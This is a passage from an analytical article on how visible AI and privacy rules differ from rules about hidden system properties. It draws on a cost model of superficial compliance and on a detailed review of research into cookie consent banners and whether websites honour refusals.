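# AI rules that target visible notices and AI rules that target hidden model properties

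## Visible notices and hidden properties as targets of AI rules

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by placing duties on the companies that build or use it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. These duties differ a great deal in how easily an outsider can tell whether a company has complied. A person who opens a chat window can see whether it carries a notice that the other party is a machine, but can't tell just by looking whether the system behind it will withstand an attack.

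This matters because a company may find it cheaper to supply what a checker looks at without serving the rule's purpose, which is known here as superficial compliance. Examples include a "refuse" button that isn't connected to anything and a safety report that nobody used to make anything safer. How cheap and tempting superficial compliance is varies with the kind of duty.

### Three kinds of rule

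An interface rule requires a company to provide something that users or inspectors can see directly, such as a label, button or notice. For example, Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies, in most cases, to tell people who deal with a chatbot that it is a machine.

A property rule concerns how a system behaves or what it can do. Article 15 of the same law requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be robust, meaning they keep working despite errors, unusual inputs and deliberate attacks. A checker has to infer robustness from tests or inspection.

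A reporting rule requires someone to produce or publish a document about a property. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit, in which an independent auditor calculates how the tool's selection or scoring rates differ by sex and race. Anyone can read the summary, but it is only evidence about whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

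Legal scholars have drawn similar distinctions. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates "mandates", which prescribe conduct, from "evaluation obligations", which require a firm to show that it has considered the risks but do not prescribe the result. The older *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) separates disclosure meant to inform the public, where the information is itself the goal, from disclosure meant to make managers notice a problem and change what they do. This helps explain why two equally visible disclosures can differ in how directly they achieve their purpose. A chatbot notice is mostly of the first type and has largely achieved its purpose once a person has read and understood it, whereas a published bias audit achieves very little until somebody acts on it.

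### What a checker can see

What counts as observable depends on the checker's tools and access, so the boundary between these categories can shift. For most of the twentieth century, for example, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". They could detect rotten meat this way, but not bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but as Coglianese and Lazer point out, results take time, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before they arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so one sample is not enough. The time and number of samples required limit how often anyone tests.

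A regulator with "black-box" access to an AI system can send it inputs and read its outputs, but cannot look inside. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that the regulator then has to infer compliance from behaviour on a finite set of test cases. With access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training records, the same regulator could check more. Regulators in other fields already have similar access. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that drug inspectors enter factories and that tax authorities can demand a firm's books. It also warns that financial firms tend to game their stress tests, and that AI firms might have considerable leeway to manipulate whatever they share.

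More information does not always help a regulator. Gillis and colleagues give a toy example of a lender that can choose among three lending algorithms: a risky one, a conservative one, and an imprecise one that just adds noise. The regulator wants to keep the lender from using the risky algorithm in bad economic times. Real lending models are too complex to read in full, so the regulator relies on a simplified description that sorts the algorithms into two groups. If the description captures overall behaviour, it may put the risky and conservative algorithms in the same group, and the regulator then cannot enforce anything. If it separates the risky algorithm from the other two, the regulator has all the information it needs. Both descriptions are equally coarse, but the second is useful because it captures what the firm and the regulator disagree about.

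So a duty can move between the two kinds, and it can also have features of both. People can't see a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark hidden in an AI-generated image, but someone with the right detector can easily find it. A cookie consent banner, which asks website visitors to accept or refuse tracking, has a visible button, but checking what the site does after the click requires software that records the cookies and network traffic.

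### Three ways to fail

People who say that companies "don't comply" with a rule may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The required thing may be missing, as when a chatbot has no notice. This is the easiest failure to find and count. A checker needs to know what to look for and where.

A required feature may also be present without serving its purpose. A notice in pale grey type at the foot of a page might satisfy the wording of a law and inform nobody. A researcher has to study the page's users as well as the page to establish that. This failure can occur without any cheating. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, discuss a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer could comply fully, and the model could still learn to discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race. The fault in that case lies in the rule, which targets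 an input that is easy to specify instead of the outcome that lawmakers care about.

Finally, a visible notice may make a false claim about a hidden property. A test report might describe a system as resistant to attack when simple attacks defeat it, or a website might keep tracking users who click its "refuse" button. To detect this, a checker must measure the property itself and compare the result with the claim.

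Mixing up whether a notice exists, whether people understand it, and whether it is true leads to bad inferences. A survey that finds a notice on nearly every website doesn't show whether visitors understood the notices or whether the notices were true.

### A simple cost model

Why would a firm display one required thing honestly and fake another? A little arithmetic goes a long way here. Take a firm that cares only about minimising its costs. Complying in substance costs it S. Producing the mere appearance of compliance costs A. A check exposes the appearance with probability p, and the penalty is then F. A firm that complies pays S. A firm that fakes pays A for certain and, on average, another pF in penalties. So it complies when S is less than A + pF, or equivalently when

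S − A < pF

The left side is what the firm saves by faking, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. The table applies this to three duties. All its numbers are invented, including the €1 million penalty used for each duty.

| Duty (invented figures) | S | A | S − A | p | pF | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot label | €2,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | 90% | €900,000 | Comply |
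| Cookie opt-out | €200,000 | €10,000 | €190,000 | 5% | €50,000 | Fake |
| Robustness duty | €1,500,000 | €100,000 | €1,400,000 | 2% | €20,000 | Fake |

Suppose that complying with the chatbot label rule means putting a notice in every chat window, and that faking compliance means putting one only on the home page. The two cost nearly the same, because a label consists mostly of what users see. The chance of detection is high, but it hardly needs to be, since catching one fake in a thousand would already be enough for the firm to do as well by complying as by faking. The firm also has no reason to leave the label out altogether, since anyone can notice that it is missing.

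Most of the cost of honoring a cookie opt-out is the advertising income that the site loses when refusals take effect. A site can fake compliance with a button that records the click but leaves the trackers running. To make compliance cheaper than faking it, a regulator would have to catch more than 19% of fakes or raise the fine above €3.8 million.

The robustness duty is harder to enforce. Complying requires a firm to attack its own system, retrain it and monitor it in use, but the firm can appear to comply by reporting results from some easy tests. Faking compliance saves the firm more than the entire fine, so it would still fake even if the inspector caught every case. At a 2% detection rate, the fine would have to exceed €70 million to deter faking. If an outside tester with better access could raise detection to 50%, a fine above €2.8 million would be enough.

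Better detection also costs money. In another part of their lending example, Gillis and colleagues compare a regulator who audits the lender's model before release with one who audits only after a risky model has been used in a bad economy. With the numbers they chose, both policies induce the lender to behave well, and the delayed audit costs a quarter as much on average. However, the harm may already have happened before the delayed audit begins.

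Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a firm that also decides how much to actually reduce harm. In their model, an AI vendor sells to a customer who requires a minimum level of "auditability", roughly the documentation and access that make checking possible. The vendor supplies exactly the minimum, because anything more costs money and makes its own faults easier to prove. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify.

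In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, harm occurs with probability 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate the harm. When the customer would find it very hard to change suppliers and there is no independent audit, the vendor reduces the probability to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, because a customer who can credibly leave has more reason to monitor. Easier switching combined with strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The vendor's auditability is identical in all three settings, so a checker who looked only at auditability could not tell them apart. Burnat and Davidson set nearly all the other parameters to 1, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real vendors.

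A fine counts in the inequality only if someone can collect it, and Curl and Rozenshtein stress that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within reach of the courts. For an anonymous or foreign developer, F may be close to zero whatever the statute provides. Raising fines can also have diminishing returns. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) simulates a contest between an auditor and an AI operator who must remove the influence of deleted personal data from a trained model. In that simulation, higher fines improve compliance less and less beyond a certain point.

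Tests can also give wrong results. Suppose a firm that has honestly done the work still fails the check with probability r. Complying now costs S + rF, and the condition becomes S − A < (p − r)F. If a test fails honest and faking firms equally often, then p equals r, the right side is zero, and no fine, however large, gives firms a reason to comply. This danger is much greater for robustness than for labels, because an inspector will rarely overlook a notice that is there, but a finite set of test cases can easily fail a sound system or pass a brittle one.

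The model leaves out reputation. A company known to have lied about safety may lose far more than the fine. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a food processor known for making people ill will not stay in business very long, but that it is difficult to trace contamination to a particular plant. Reputation therefore also depends on detection, and it deters least where the property is well hidden.

The model also leaves out good faith. Many engineers want their systems to work, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. The inequality does not determine their behavior, so a model that predicts faking whenever it is advantageous will overpredict it.

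The model also assumes that everyone knows what counts as compliance, which is often untrue. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. If a rule says only that a firm must be "fair", the firm cannot calculate S, and a regulator cannot easily tell fake compliance from an honest choice of a different definition.

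### Effort moves to the measured task

A visible requirement can displace a hidden one even without faking, because an honest firm with limited staff may just work on whatever gets checked. The classic economic treatment, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents would prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the narrow basics that standardised tests cover.

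Their model lets a worker divide effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. How large a bonus should the employer attach to the measured task? The answer turns on this expression:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the employer's gain from a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The whole expression is therefore the net gain from rewarding what can be measured. The employer then scales the bonus down further, because a noisy measure exposes the worker to risk. When the tasks compete strongly, the net gain can be negative even though the measured work is valuable. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

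Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result in an example about home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous and attentive to detail. Suppose that a job done with no attention to quality is worthless, and that the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed fee and does not mind how it is split between speed and quality. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour spent on quality loses the contractor some of the bonus. The contractor therefore spends every hour on speed, and the job is worthless. A fixed fee is better for the homeowner than any bonus. The result is this extreme because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, and that the contractor takes no particular pride in the work.

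The theory applies only by analogy, because regulators do not pay companies wages. Still, a compliance team that faces fines for missing paperwork but none for a brittle system is in much the same position as the contractor. The analogy is weak for a chatbot label, which takes so little work that it hardly displaces other tasks. It is stronger for reporting rules, where the engineers who write the documentation might otherwise be testing the system. Besides weakening the incentive, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

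### Choosing a rule by what a regulator can measure

Lawmakers could also start from the measurement problem and choose the type of rule to suit it. Coglianese and Lazer take this approach. In their account, a firm plans, acts and produces outputs, and a rule can intervene at any stage. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based rules specify a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to analyse its own hazards and draw up a plan to control them, often with records that an inspector can examine.

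The choice between performance, technology and management-based rules depends on how easily government can measure the result, how similar the regulated firms are, and how much they change over time. If the result is easy to measure, performance rules are attractive because each firm can look for its own least expensive way to comply. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, a technology rule can work because the same requirement suits them all. If the result is hard to measure and firms differ widely, neither kind of rule will work well, and the case for management-based rules is strongest because firms know their own processes much better than any inspector does.

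Performance rules correspond closely to property rules, and firms following management-based rules produce many of the documents that reporting rules require. An interface rule loosely resembles a technology rule, because in both cases lawmakers name a thing and firms install it. But a technology rule may also cover hidden equipment, such as a valve deep inside a factory.

Coglianese and Crum consider most AI difficult to regulate because systems vary widely and change quickly, and the outputs of concern can be too numerous to list, hard to define, or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They therefore favour management-based rules, and identify Article 9 of the AI Act as one because it requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can be given the same performance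 test as any other brake.

A management-based rule, however, only moves the measurement problem to the plan. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this with a model of costs and expected penalties in which a firm decides first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. A duty to plan is sufficient when a firm would not otherwise have planned but discovers, once it does, that the changes pay for themselves. Massachusetts relied on this idea in a law on toxic chemicals that requires firms to write reduction plans but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

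Coglianese and Lazer think that, more often, both the planning and the changes cost the firm more than it gains. Such a firm has a motive to treat planning as a "paper exercise", and may prefer not to learn about its own hazards. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem which the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not looking. An AI developer that would have to repair any dangerous flaw it found could face the same calculation.

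The record of such rules is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that link planning laws to lower toxic air pollution, and food safety planning to fewer foodborne illnesses. But early inspections of food safety planning went poorly. US meat inspectors were in the plants continuously but could generally judge only whether a plant was following its plan. They lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it. In about half of the visits, the production line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork.

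## Cookie consent banners as they appear on the screen

Researchers have been counting and testing cookie consent banners since the late 2010s, so there is a fairly long record of how companies respond to an interface rule. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies store the contents of a shopping basket or keep a user logged in. Others let advertising companies recognise the same person across websites, and European law is strict about this second kind.

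### What the law requires

Two EU laws apply to cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, covers storing a cookie on someone's device or reading it back. Under its Article 5(3), a site must first explain the purpose clearly and obtain consent, unless the cookie is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers what companies do with the personal data they collect, and defines consent for both laws. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and given through a clear affirmative act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

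Neither law prescribes a banner, and Article 5(3) does not mention a "reject" button. Most regulators inferred the button from the general standard for consent, reasoning that consent is not free if refusing takes more work than accepting. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set up a taskforce to compare their views. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023), a "vast majority" of regulators held that any layer (screen) of a banner with a consent button must also offer a way to refuse. A few thought they could not penalise a missing reject option, because the directive does not mention one.

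The taskforce was more cautious about design. It ruled out a "refuse" link placed in a paragraph of text with nothing to draw the eye to it. But it declined to set any general standard for colour or contrast, and said regulators must judge each banner individually. Its one example of a manifestly misleading button had text so faint that virtually no user could read it. So software can check some parts of the standard, such as whether a box starts ticked, while others need a person's judgement.

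### How the banner became the usual response

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) traces consent notices to the 2009 amendment of the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR then made them much more common. Among 6,579 popular European websites, the share with a notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect. Meanwhile, the number of third-party services on European websites barely changed.

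Most of these early notices gave visitors nothing to decide. Utz and colleagues inspected a random sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018. On the first screen, 28% offered no option and 68% offered only a confirmation button such as "OK". Only about 4% let visitors refuse anything without opening another screen. 92% linked to a privacy policy or a similar page, which takes a site almost no effort.

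Some owners may have misunderstood the law, since the EU's Court of Justice did not rule until 2019 that pre-ticked boxes had been invalid even under the rules that preceded the GDPR. But the design of the notices suggests that many owners wanted visitors to accept cookies. In the same sample, 57% used dark patterns such as a brightly coloured "accept" button or settings hidden behind a faint link.

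### How design changes choices

To measure the effects of such designs, Utz and colleagues worked with a German shopping website and showed different banners to 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. The banners were functional, and few visitors knew they were in an experiment when they made their choice.

The banner's position alone made a large difference. 37% of visitors responded to a box in the bottom left corner, compared with 3% for a thin bar across the top. Utz and colleagues suspect the box got more responses because it covered text people were trying to read.

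Pre-ticked boxes had a much bigger effect. Two of the banners listed the same categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a tick box beside each. The boxes started out ticked in one version and empty in the other. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes started out ticked, and 0.16% did when they started out empty. When the many people who ignored the banner are included, around 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything in versions with pre-ticked boxes, compared with under 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

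Utz and colleagues studied a single shopping site where most visitors stay for under ten seconds. Because it is hard to generalise from such a site, they compared their result with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners. Across about 3 million choices on 2,000 websites, 98.84% of users accepted when the boxes were ticked by default and 5.59% when they were not. The exact rates clearly depend on the site, but the gap is very large in both datasets.

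The evidence on colour is weaker. Highlighting the only button on a banner raised acceptance among mobile users from 39% to 51%. However, *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023) describes two later experiments that did not confirm an effect of colour, perhaps because people had grown used to the trick. One did find a strong effect from showing the refusal option as a link instead of a button.

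*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested how the design of consent pop-ups affects whether people accept. Forty people in the United States used a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the websites they normally visited. Each person saw eight designs, four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. In 93% of interactions, people never went past the first page. The acceptance rate did not differ between pop-ups that blocked the page and bars that people could ignore.

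The sample was only 40 people, mostly young and university-educated, and recruited largely through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues argue that such people should cope with consent pop-ups better than most, so the effect on the general public could be larger. When participants saw a summary of their choices, 25 of the 40 said it did not fully match their ideal settings, and the most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups.

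A reject button takes little work to program, but it is expensive for a website that depends on advertising. If a million visitors a year answer the banner, a 22-point difference in the consent rate means 220,000 fewer consents.

### What websites offered in 2019

Nouwens and colleagues also checked how many real banners met the legal standard. Many websites install a product from a consent-software vendor (a "consent management platform"), which displays the banner, records the answer and passes it on to advertising companies. In September 2019, the researchers ran a program over the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK and found 680 with banners from the five most popular vendors, which they extracted.

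A consent banner had to meet three minimum conditions. Consent had to be an explicit act, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three. About a third counted actions such as scrolling or merely visiting the page as consent, and 56% had pre-ticked boxes. Half had no "reject all" button. Most of the rest put it on a second screen, so only 12.6% of all the sites made refusing as quick as accepting.

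The 11.8% is an upper limit, because the program could not check colours, wording or whether the information was adequate. The sites listed a median of 315 outside companies that might receive a visitor's data. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Visitors are unlikely to read that much before opening a news article, so their consent is probably not informed.

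### Six years of archived banners

A snapshot like this can't show whether banners improve, so in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) studied old copies of websites. They chose 11,364 sites across the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, up to 500 per country. For each site, they took copies from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024, using two public archives, HTTPArchive and the Wayback Machine. They loaded each copy in a browser cut off from the live web so that the old banner would appear again, then used software to find the banner and classify its buttons.

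By September 2024 the software detected a banner on 4,060 of the sites. Of the 2,479 sites that had one throughout, 73 (2.94%) offered both an accept and a reject option in September 2018, and 760 (30.66%) did six years later. The increase was fastest during 2022 and again from December 2023 to the end of the study. Dimova and colleagues could not identify a single cause for the second surge.

This improvement is large, but the measure is generous. Dimova and colleagues count a banner as compliant if it has a reject option at any layer, so a button two clicks deep counts as much as one next to "accept". This matters in the UK, where half of the banners had a "reject all" button somewhere, but only a quarter of those buttons were as quick to reach as "accept all". Dimova and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of several countries by Nouwens and others, which found that only 15% of banners met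 minimal requirements.

When Dimova and colleagues inspected 500 sites by hand, they found that their method had captured only 53% of the banners. Vendors' banners load in several steps, and HTTPArchive sometimes misses a step. Since the big vendors' banners have reject buttons more often than average, the true share with a reject button could be higher than 30.66%. But the software also failed to flag about a third of the banners that lacked a reject option, which could make that figure too high. The upward trend is more reliable than the share measured at any one date.

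### Regulators' cases and guidance

Dimova and colleagues found that banners with a reject option were more common in countries where the national regulator had brought more cookie cases (r = 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between countries). The correlation with whether official guidance on banners existed was stronger (r = 0.62). In September 2024, the share of banners with a reject option averaged about 38% in countries with guidance and 24% in countries without.

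The table shows seven of the 23 countries that Dimova and colleagues compared.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Fines | First guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None listed | 2020 |
| Austria | 44% | 19 | None listed | 2023 |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019 |
| Slovakia | 43% | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
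| Poland | 20% | 2 | €40,000 | None listed |
| Bulgaria | 14% | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Slovakia did about as well as France without any recorded case, fine or guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest a spillover from other countries, which is plausible because many companies use one banner across Europe. If so, comparing countries will understate the effect of enforcement. But a public that cares about privacy might produce both an active regulator and better banners, in which case the comparison will overstate the effect. With 23 countries, there is no good way to separate these explanations.

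The timing of events in France is better evidence. On 31 December 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, sanctioned Google and Meta because their banners did not let users refuse cookies on the same layer where they could accept them. It fined Google €150 million. By March 2022, 16% more of the French websites in the study had a reject option. Google announced in April that it would redesign its banner, and by September another 22% of the websites had gained a reject option.

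Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump in compliance after the CNIL published a recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the March 2021 deadline it gave companies to adapt. This fits poorly with the finding that guidance correlates more strongly with compliance than cases do. Perhaps companies learn from guidance what to do but wait for a large fine before doing it. However, the French figures rest on only 81 websites, and compliance also rose in many other countries in 2022. Vincent Toubiana, one of the study's co-authors, works at the CNIL.

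### Mass complaints from noyb

Meanwhile, a private group had shown how easy it was to check banners. noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, wrote software that detects common violations and drafts a legal complaint about each site. In May 2021 it sent drafts to more than 500 companies, told them how to change their settings and gave them a month to do so. According to the BBC's *Privacy group targets website 'cookie terror'*, 81% of the pages in this first batch had no reject option on the first page and 73% used deceptive colours.

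noyb (2021) reported that the companies had fixed 1,028 violations, 42% of the total, within 30 days. Dimova and colleagues give this figure as 42% of the sites, which greatly overstates compliance. By noyb's count, 82% of the companies were still breaking the law in some way, so it filed 422 formal complaints.

What companies fixed varied a great deal:

| Violation | Share of offending companies that fixed it |
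|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No reject option | 42% |
| Tracking without consent on grounds of "legitimate interest" | 22% |
| No easy way to withdraw consent | 18% |

Companies most often fixed pre-ticked boxes, which the GDPR explicitly rules out and the Court of Justice had already rejected. They resisted more where the law was less explicit. For withdrawing consent, noyb looked for an icon that stays on the screen, but the EDPB taskforce later concluded that regulators cannot require any particular solution. Some companies that noyb counted as offenders may therefore have had a withdrawal option that a regulator would accept.

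These figures also come from a campaigning group, and there was no comparison with similar sites that received no letter. Still, so many companies are unlikely to have repaired their banners in the same month by chance. Data from Dimova and colleagues also suggest that the letters had an effect. noyb's first batch targeted sites that used the vendor OneTrust, and the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. noyb later filed another 226 complaints with 18 authorities against sites that had ignored its warnings, according to Techzine's *EU privacy advocate goes after non-compliant cookie banners on websites*.

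The threat worked less well on the companies that stood to lose the most by complying. noyb wrote separately to 36 large websites, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter, and all refused to change. noyb's chairperson, Max Schrems, said that sites that relied heavily on advertising tended to ignore the offer to settle. Some companies told noyb they feared losing out to competitors who would not comply, and others wanted a clear ruling first.

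### The weak role of consent-software vendors

Vendors could plausibly have driven the improvement, since thousands of sites share a few of them and changing one default setting could correct many banners. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of sites using one of the 18 vendors that Dimova and colleagues tracked rose from 12% to 40%. By 2024, three companies held over 60% of that market.

In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 13% for a free product called Cookies Consent and 27% for sites with no detected vendor. This does not show that vendors cause compliance, because website owners who want to comply may choose a more careful product. Dimova and colleagues found no sign that vendors had pushed their customers to comply after the French sanctions, such as a sudden switch to compliant banners among all of one vendor's clients. Banners with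 and without a vendor improved at about the same time, which suggests that website owners were reacting to the news themselves.

Vendors have reasons not to restrict their customers' banner designs. Some sell "consent optimisation", which lets customers test which design gets the most people to accept. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular set-up tools still let website owners choose implied consent for European visitors, which EU law does not allow. They proposed that regulators require vendors to offer only lawful designs. Regulators have mostly pursued website owners instead, so it is unclear how vendors would respond to direct pressure.

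### Minimal effort and cheap checks

A pessimist could conclude from this record that visible duties invite minimal effort. The law required free and informed consent, and most companies responded with an "OK" button. When regulators asked for a reject option, many companies put it on a second screen, where hardly anyone would find it. Schrems complained that some sites that added the option after noyb's letters made it hard to read.

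Enforcers have given less attention to the wording of banners, which is still poor. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the banner texts of 200 websites and found that they required roughly a college graduate's reading level, although the GDPR demands "clear and plain language". Rewriting the texts lowered this to a seventh-grade level but could not restore legally required details that the originals had left out.

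A more hopeful reading is that rules about visible notices are easy to check, so enforcement can change what companies do. There is good evidence for this with buttons and tick boxes. A small organisation used a computer program to scan for violations and got companies to fix over a thousand of them in a month, before anyone had paid a fine. No comparable scan could check whether an AI system is robust.

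For years, though, companies left out a button that anyone could have noticed was missing. Even when a violation is visible, the chance of a penalty can be close to zero if no one with authority is checking, so lawmakers can't rely on visibility alone to enforce a requirement that threatens revenue. Dimova and colleagues found only 287 relevant cookie cases in a public database of more than 2,000 national decisions.

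The feature that enforcers check also matters. The experiment by Nouwens and colleagues suggests that a reject button on the first page changes what people choose, while one on a later page has little effect. A regulator who counted a reject button on any page would give both designs equal credit.

### The later French fines

In September 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, in part for breaking the rules on cookies. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) describes compliance as improving but warns about the growing use of "cookie walls", which make accepting cookies a condition of using a service. The CNIL does not consider these illegal in themselves, provided the alternatives are balanced and none is made harder to choose than another.

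Smaller offenders now face a faster procedure, in which a single official decides the case. Between June and October 2026 the CNIL issued 38 such sanctions, on cookies and several other subjects, and 23 of them began with a complaint. None can exceed €20,000, and the CNIL cannot name the organisation. A fine of that size may be enough to make a small business add a button, but it is a minor expense for a site that earns much more from tracking.

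The fine announced in October 2026 shows the limits of checking what is on the screen. After a complaint from noyb, the CNIL fined two companies of the French retailer Fnac €7 million. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* explains that Fnac's mobile app had sent records of the products people viewed to an outside domain without their consent, which no user could have seen happening. Inspectors examined the app in March 2024, more than two and a half years before the fine.

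## Whether websites obey the choice made in the banner

A visitor who clicks "reject" sees the banner disappear, whether or not the site stops tracking. The reject buttons that spread after 2018 therefore protect people only on sites that honor the choice. Researchers use crawlers to check whether sites do so. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit many websites and record what each one does.

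### How a crawler tests a refusal

The largest of these tests comes from Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. Their crawler worked roughly like this:

1. It opened each site in a browser with a German internet address, so that the site would treat it as a European visitor.
2. It looked for a banner, meaning a page element that matched an ad blocker's list or sat on top of the rest of the page, and that used the word "cookie" in a sentence with a verb.
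3. It read the text on each button and classified it as accept, reject, close, save, settings or other. To confirm a choice, it clicked the button and checked that the banner vanished.
4. After clicking "reject", it scrolled through some of the site's other pages, where many cookies first appear, and recorded the cookies that the site set.
5. It repeated the visit separately for each other choice, including accepting everything and doing nothing.
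6. A second program sorted the cookies by purpose. If at least two of them served analytics or advertising, the crawler counted the site as tracking.

The last step is the most delicate because nothing in a cookie reliably shows its purpose. Sites need no consent for strictly necessary cookies, and they often store a cookie to remember a refusal, so a crawler that counted every cookie would flag compliant sites. Bouhoula and colleagues used a classifier trained on cookies labelled by three consent-software vendors, with features such as the cookie's name and lifetime. They required two suspicious cookies before flagging a site because one might be a mistake.

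They also inspected 500 sites by hand. The crawler had flagged 54 of these for ignoring a refusal, 49 of them correctly. In one of the five false alarms, it had mistaken a "close" button for a "reject" button. In the other four, public databases did not list the cookies as advertising or analytics. The crawler also missed 29 of the 78 sites that ignored a refusal, so most of its errors favoured the websites.

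This kind of checking takes little computing power. The crawler ran on a single consumer PC and covered about 300 sites an hour, so the whole list of 97,090 sites takes about two weeks. Bouhoula and colleagues warn, however, that a person has to confirm each violation before a regulator can issue a fine.

### A correct record of the refusal, and tracking anyway

An earlier study by Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) found much better compliance. It covered sites that use the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising industry standard for storing a visitor's answer in a coded string that advertising companies can read. According to Bouhoula and colleagues, the 2020 study found that 10% of sites registered consent before the visitor made a choice, and 5% registered consent after a refusal.

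Bouhoula and colleagues looked at sites that use the same framework and found tracking cookies before any choice on 85.6% of them. Among those with a reject button, 81.9% had tracking cookies after a refusal. The two studies covered different sites in different years, but their results probably differ mainly because Matte and colleagues read the stored answer, while Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies. It seems that the software usually recorded refusals correctly but the trackers ran anyway, so a regulator who inspected only the stored answers would have found little wrong.

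Bouhoula and colleagues found a reject button on 16,231 sites across all kinds of banner. On 10,615 of these (65.4%), the crawler still found analytics or advertising cookies after refusing them. If the error rate from the hand check applied throughout, removing the false alarms would lower the figure to about 59%, not counting any cases the crawler missed. Only 16.2% of the sites that ignored refusals claimed a "legitimate interest" in tracking people who refuse, and the EDPB's taskforce had already rejected this as a way around the consent rule for cookies.

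The study's overall violation rate of 72.2% is the share of the 85,443 successfully crawled sites that had at least one violation of any kind, such as tracking with no banner.

### Why one study reports 65% and another 23%

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, report what looks like far better behaviour. They crawled 14,000 sites between January and October 2025: 2,000 from the EU, 2,000 with US addresses ending in ".us", and 10,000 of the most popular sites worldwide. In the EU sample, 44% set cookies before the visitor consented, and 23% still set them after the visitor refused.

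The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that disobedience fell by almost two thirds in two years. Bouhoula and colleagues divided by the number of sites with a reject button, since only those sites can ignore a click on it. Singh and colleagues divided by all 838 EU sites where they found a banner, including those that offered no way to refuse. Dividing the 10,615 sites that the earlier study counted as disobeying by all 48,843 of its sites with a banner gives almost the same result as the newer study.

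| | Bouhoula and colleagues | Singh and colleagues, EU sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that ignored a refusal | 10,615 | 196 |
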